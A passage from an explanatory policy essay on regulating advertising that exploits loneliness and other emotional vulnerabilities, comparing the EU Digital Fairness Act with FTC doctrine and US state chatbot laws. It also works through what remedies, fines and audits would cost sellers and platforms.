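Industry groups had argued against one in the weeks before. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports on a discussion the technology trade group held in September, at which participants objected that a company would have to collect or infer more about people to find out who was vulnerable. The Austrian branch of the advertising association IAB made the same point the day after the proposal appeared. Medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the branch's vice-president, Rut Morawetz, called it a contradiction to demand that companies detect users' feelings in real time, since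 they would need data that the GDPR protects.

A shop can't treat lonely people gently without finding out who they are, so this is a good objection to a duty to protect them. It is weaker against a ban on using loneliness to sell, because a shop that never infers anyone's mood would comply without collecting any data. The proposal already takes this approach for minors and for vulnerable people offered personalised prices, stating that traders need not process extra data to identify them. The objection is somewhat stronger when software learns to find lonely people without being told to, because the company might then have to measure loneliness to discover that it was breaking the law.

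BEUC supported the proposal the day before publication and called for "clear redlines" where websites exploit vulnerabilities. Its earlier list of demands went further. BEUC (2026) asked for protection against unfair personalisation and pointed to commercial profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". EDRi (2026) wanted a separate regulation on "structural fairness" because the existing rules predate software that profiles people and optimises itself. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A missed opportunity"), complains that the proposal leaves tracking and the data trade untouched, although journalists had found that the industry sorts people into revealing categories such as gambling addiction.

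Opponents also question the evidence. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another technology trade group, points out that the Commission's own scrutiny board found the evidence for new rules not robust enough. That opinion, from October 2024, concerned the earlier review. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment has since estimated that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, but the estimate covers everything from subscription traps to games, so it doesn't show what a ban on emotional advertising would be worth.

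### American law

If Ruth lived in the United States, her main federal protection would be the law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC has separate tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The boot advertisement is not deceptive under this test, because the walks exist. The FTC could argue that the shop misled Ruth by not telling her why she was seeing the advertisement, but sellers have never had to explain their choice of audience, and she would know it was an advertisement.

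Broken promises are a much easier case. If a chatbot company promised to keep advertisements away from conversations about mental health and then used those conversations to choose which advertisements to show, the FTC could call that deception without proving that anyone bought anything. In 2023 the FTC made BetterHelp, an online therapy service, pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private.

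A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A small loss to many people can count as substantial. But in its 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Feeling worse after an advertisement therefore isn't enough, and neither is buying boots that Ruth can return. For the loan, the FTC could add up the fees paid by everyone the lender reached this way. The lender would reply that Ruth could have refused. The FTC could answer that its statement treats an injury as hard to avoid if the seller takes advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making, and mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers.

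Neither test requires proof of intent, which would help the FTC when software has found the method by itself. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of this law, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for customers. A company might reasonably expect to keep whatever it earned before the FTC told it to stop.

States have gone further, though mostly for particular services. In 2025, Utah passed the law that most closely fits Ruth's case. It bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The fine can reach $2,500 per violation, more than the boot shop's margin on 60 pairs. But the law covers only chatbots presented as offering something like therapy, so Ruth could get the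 same advertisement after typing the same words to a general assistant.

California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, deals with suicide prevention and requires extra safeguards for minors, but it doesn't restrict advertising. People can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A Maryland privacy law that took effect in October 2025 bans the sale of sensitive data. It also bans targeted advertising to people a company knows, or should know, are under 18. The law would do little to protect a lonely adult unless the data also revealed something like a health condition. State attorneys general can also use general consumer laws, and the penalties can be far larger than the FTC usually obtains, as they were for Meta in New Mexico.

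### What each remedy does to the seller's sum

In the earlier example, tailoring earned the boot shop an extra $840 on a $10,000 campaign. Remedies can reduce that gain in different ways. The assumptions below are invented, except for the figure for labels, which comes from the e-book experiment.

| Remedy | Assumption | What is left of the $840 |
|---|---|---|
| Label explaining the advertisement | Cuts the effect by 17% | $700 |
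| Off switch | 10% of people use it | $756 |
| Consent in advance | 30% of people agree | $252 |
| Ban on using mood | Other data recovers a quarter of the effect | $210 |
| Duty of loyalty | The shop gives up 7 of the 21 extra sales | $560 |
| Audit | The shop pays $2,000 | −$1,160 |
| Fine | 2% chance of paying $50,000 | −$160 |

**Labels** are cheap for everyone and remove little profit, and the drop of 17% could even be due to chance.

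The effect of requiring **consent** depends mostly on the default. An off switch and advance consent give people the same choice, but the shop keeps three times as much of the profit with an off switch because most people never change their settings. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the Digital Fairness Act for relying largely on off switches to deal with addictive features, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that companies could blame the law. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that such features be off by default. Consent would work worst for someone like Ruth at midnight, who may agree to anything that lets her continue her conversation.

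**Bans on data** vary enormously in cost. A ban on using mood can take away at most what mood-based tailoring earns. A ban on all the data behind targeting would cost much more. When Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated what would happen if Meta's advertisers lost data on purchases made elsewhere, the cost of winning a customer rose by 31%. If that happened to the boot shop, its $10,000 would bring 229 customers instead of 300, and a profit of $2,000 would become a loss of about $840. (The match with the gain from tailoring is a coincidence.)

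Euronews (2025) published a warning that the Digital Fairness Act might in effect ban the use of personal data in advertising, which would raise costs and reduce the reach of small businesses. That worry is reasonable for a broad ban, but it doesn't apply to the narrow ban that Article 12 leaves out, which would still let the shop show boots to people who hike.

**A duty of loyalty** would forbid companies from using what they know about customers against those customers' interests, much as a financial adviser may not steer a client towards a bad investment for the commission. The DSA Observatory (2026) has proposed something similar for Europe. Its proposal would update the "professional diligence" that the law already expects of traders, so that exploiting a digital vulnerability would itself be a breach.

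This is the only remedy in the table meant to remove the harmful sales and keep the useful ones. The shop could still tell lonely newcomers about its walks, while the lender would have to give up customers for whom the loan was a mistake. It is hard to decide which of the 21 extra buyers the shop served and which it exploited, and the shop itself may not know.

**Audits** have a fixed cost, so they are too expensive for one shop's campaign but easily affordable for a platform. If an audit of Meta's delivery software cost $5 million, that would be about 11 minutes of its advertising revenue at the pace of late 2026. According to *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*, the Commission explored a version of this in questionnaires that tested a duty of "fairness by design", which could require companies to assess their interfaces and algorithms before using them.

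**Fines** work only if the expected fine exceeds the gain. If a company gains G a year from a practice, and each year has a chance p of paying a fine F, the practice stops being worthwhile when

p × F > G

Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements. For Meta, that would be about $15.5 billion at its late-2026 revenue pace. If a quarter of Meta's advertising revenue, or $63 billion a year, comes from the EU, and illegal tailoring raises that by 7%, Meta would gain $4.4 billion a year. If all of that is profit, the fine would cancel the expected gain only if Meta faced at least a 28% chance each year of paying the maximum. If the practice ran for four years before being caught, Meta would have earned more from it than the largest possible fine.

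If tailoring adds only 1%, the gain is $630 million, and a 4% chance each year of the maximum fine is enough to deter it. Less effective techniques are easier to deter, so critics who doubt that emotional tailoring works should expect a modest penalty to stop it. However, actual fines are often well below the maximum, and a company can delay payment for years by appealing.

A rule that binds every seller can also leave sellers better off. In the earlier example of two shops using tailoring to take each other's customers, a ban would return $300 to each shop and cost the tool's supplier $600. The lost profit would be the supplier's, which may help explain why technology companies object to such rules more than shoe shops do.

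### Proving that software targeted an emotion

These calculations assume that a regulator can prove what happened. If the boot shop had typed "lonely people" into a form, the record would prove it. But the shop may have asked only for buyers. Software trained on clicks can find lonely people even if nobody has written a rule about loneliness or recorded the word "lonely" in Ruth's profile.

Current transparency rules don't cover this. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users the main parameters behind an advertisement, and the largest must keep a public archive of the advertisements they run. The archive may record that a shop asked for women aged 35 to 50 interested in hiking, but not which of those women the delivery software favoured or what they had in common. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*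 (2026) found that the Act has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures to prevent harm from their advertising are effective.

An outside researcher could still look for the pattern. Suppose volunteers report each evening how lonely they feel and let software record the advertisements they see. If loan advertisements make up 2% of the total on ordinary evenings and 3% on lonely ones, the researcher would need roughly 4,000 advertisements of each kind of evening to detect the difference:

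n ≈ 16 × 0.025 / 0.01² = 4,000

At 50 advertisements an evening, that is 80 lonely evenings and 80 ordinary ones. The number needed would actually be several times higher because one person's advertisements tend to resemble each other, but a few hundred volunteers could supply enough evenings within weeks.

The platform could argue that lonely people might stay up later, when lenders pay more for advertising, or that they might have been searching for loans. To rule these explanations out, an auditor with access to the system could rerun the same auctions with one kind of data hidden at a time. If the extra loan advertisements disappeared when the number of messages Ruth had received was hidden, but remained when the hour was hidden, the lender's preference for late-night advertising wouldn't explain them. Even then, the auditor would have shown that the software used a sign of loneliness,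 not that anyone at the company intended it to.

The 2005 directive's factor on misfortune applies only if the trader is aware of the customer's circumstances. Articles 12 and 13 of the Digital Fairness Act use a "reasonable certainty" standard for minors, and Article 13 also uses it for vulnerable people. Such wording protects honest sellers, but it also gives companies a reason not to investigate whom their systems target. A platform that tested whether its system targeted lonely people would acquire the knowledge that made it liable, while a rival that never ran the test could say it didn't know.

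The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, suggests a way round this by recommending that the law focus on a practice's actual or reasonably foreseeable impact on consumers, and not solely on a design's formal features. A regulator could then ask whether people who reported feeling lonely took out more loans they couldn't repay, without establishing what the software had inferred about them. Once researchers had published such a result about one platform, other platforms would find it hard to argue that the effect was unforeseeable. This approach would pose little risk to the boot shop if the newcomers who came on its Saturday walks kept the boots they bought.
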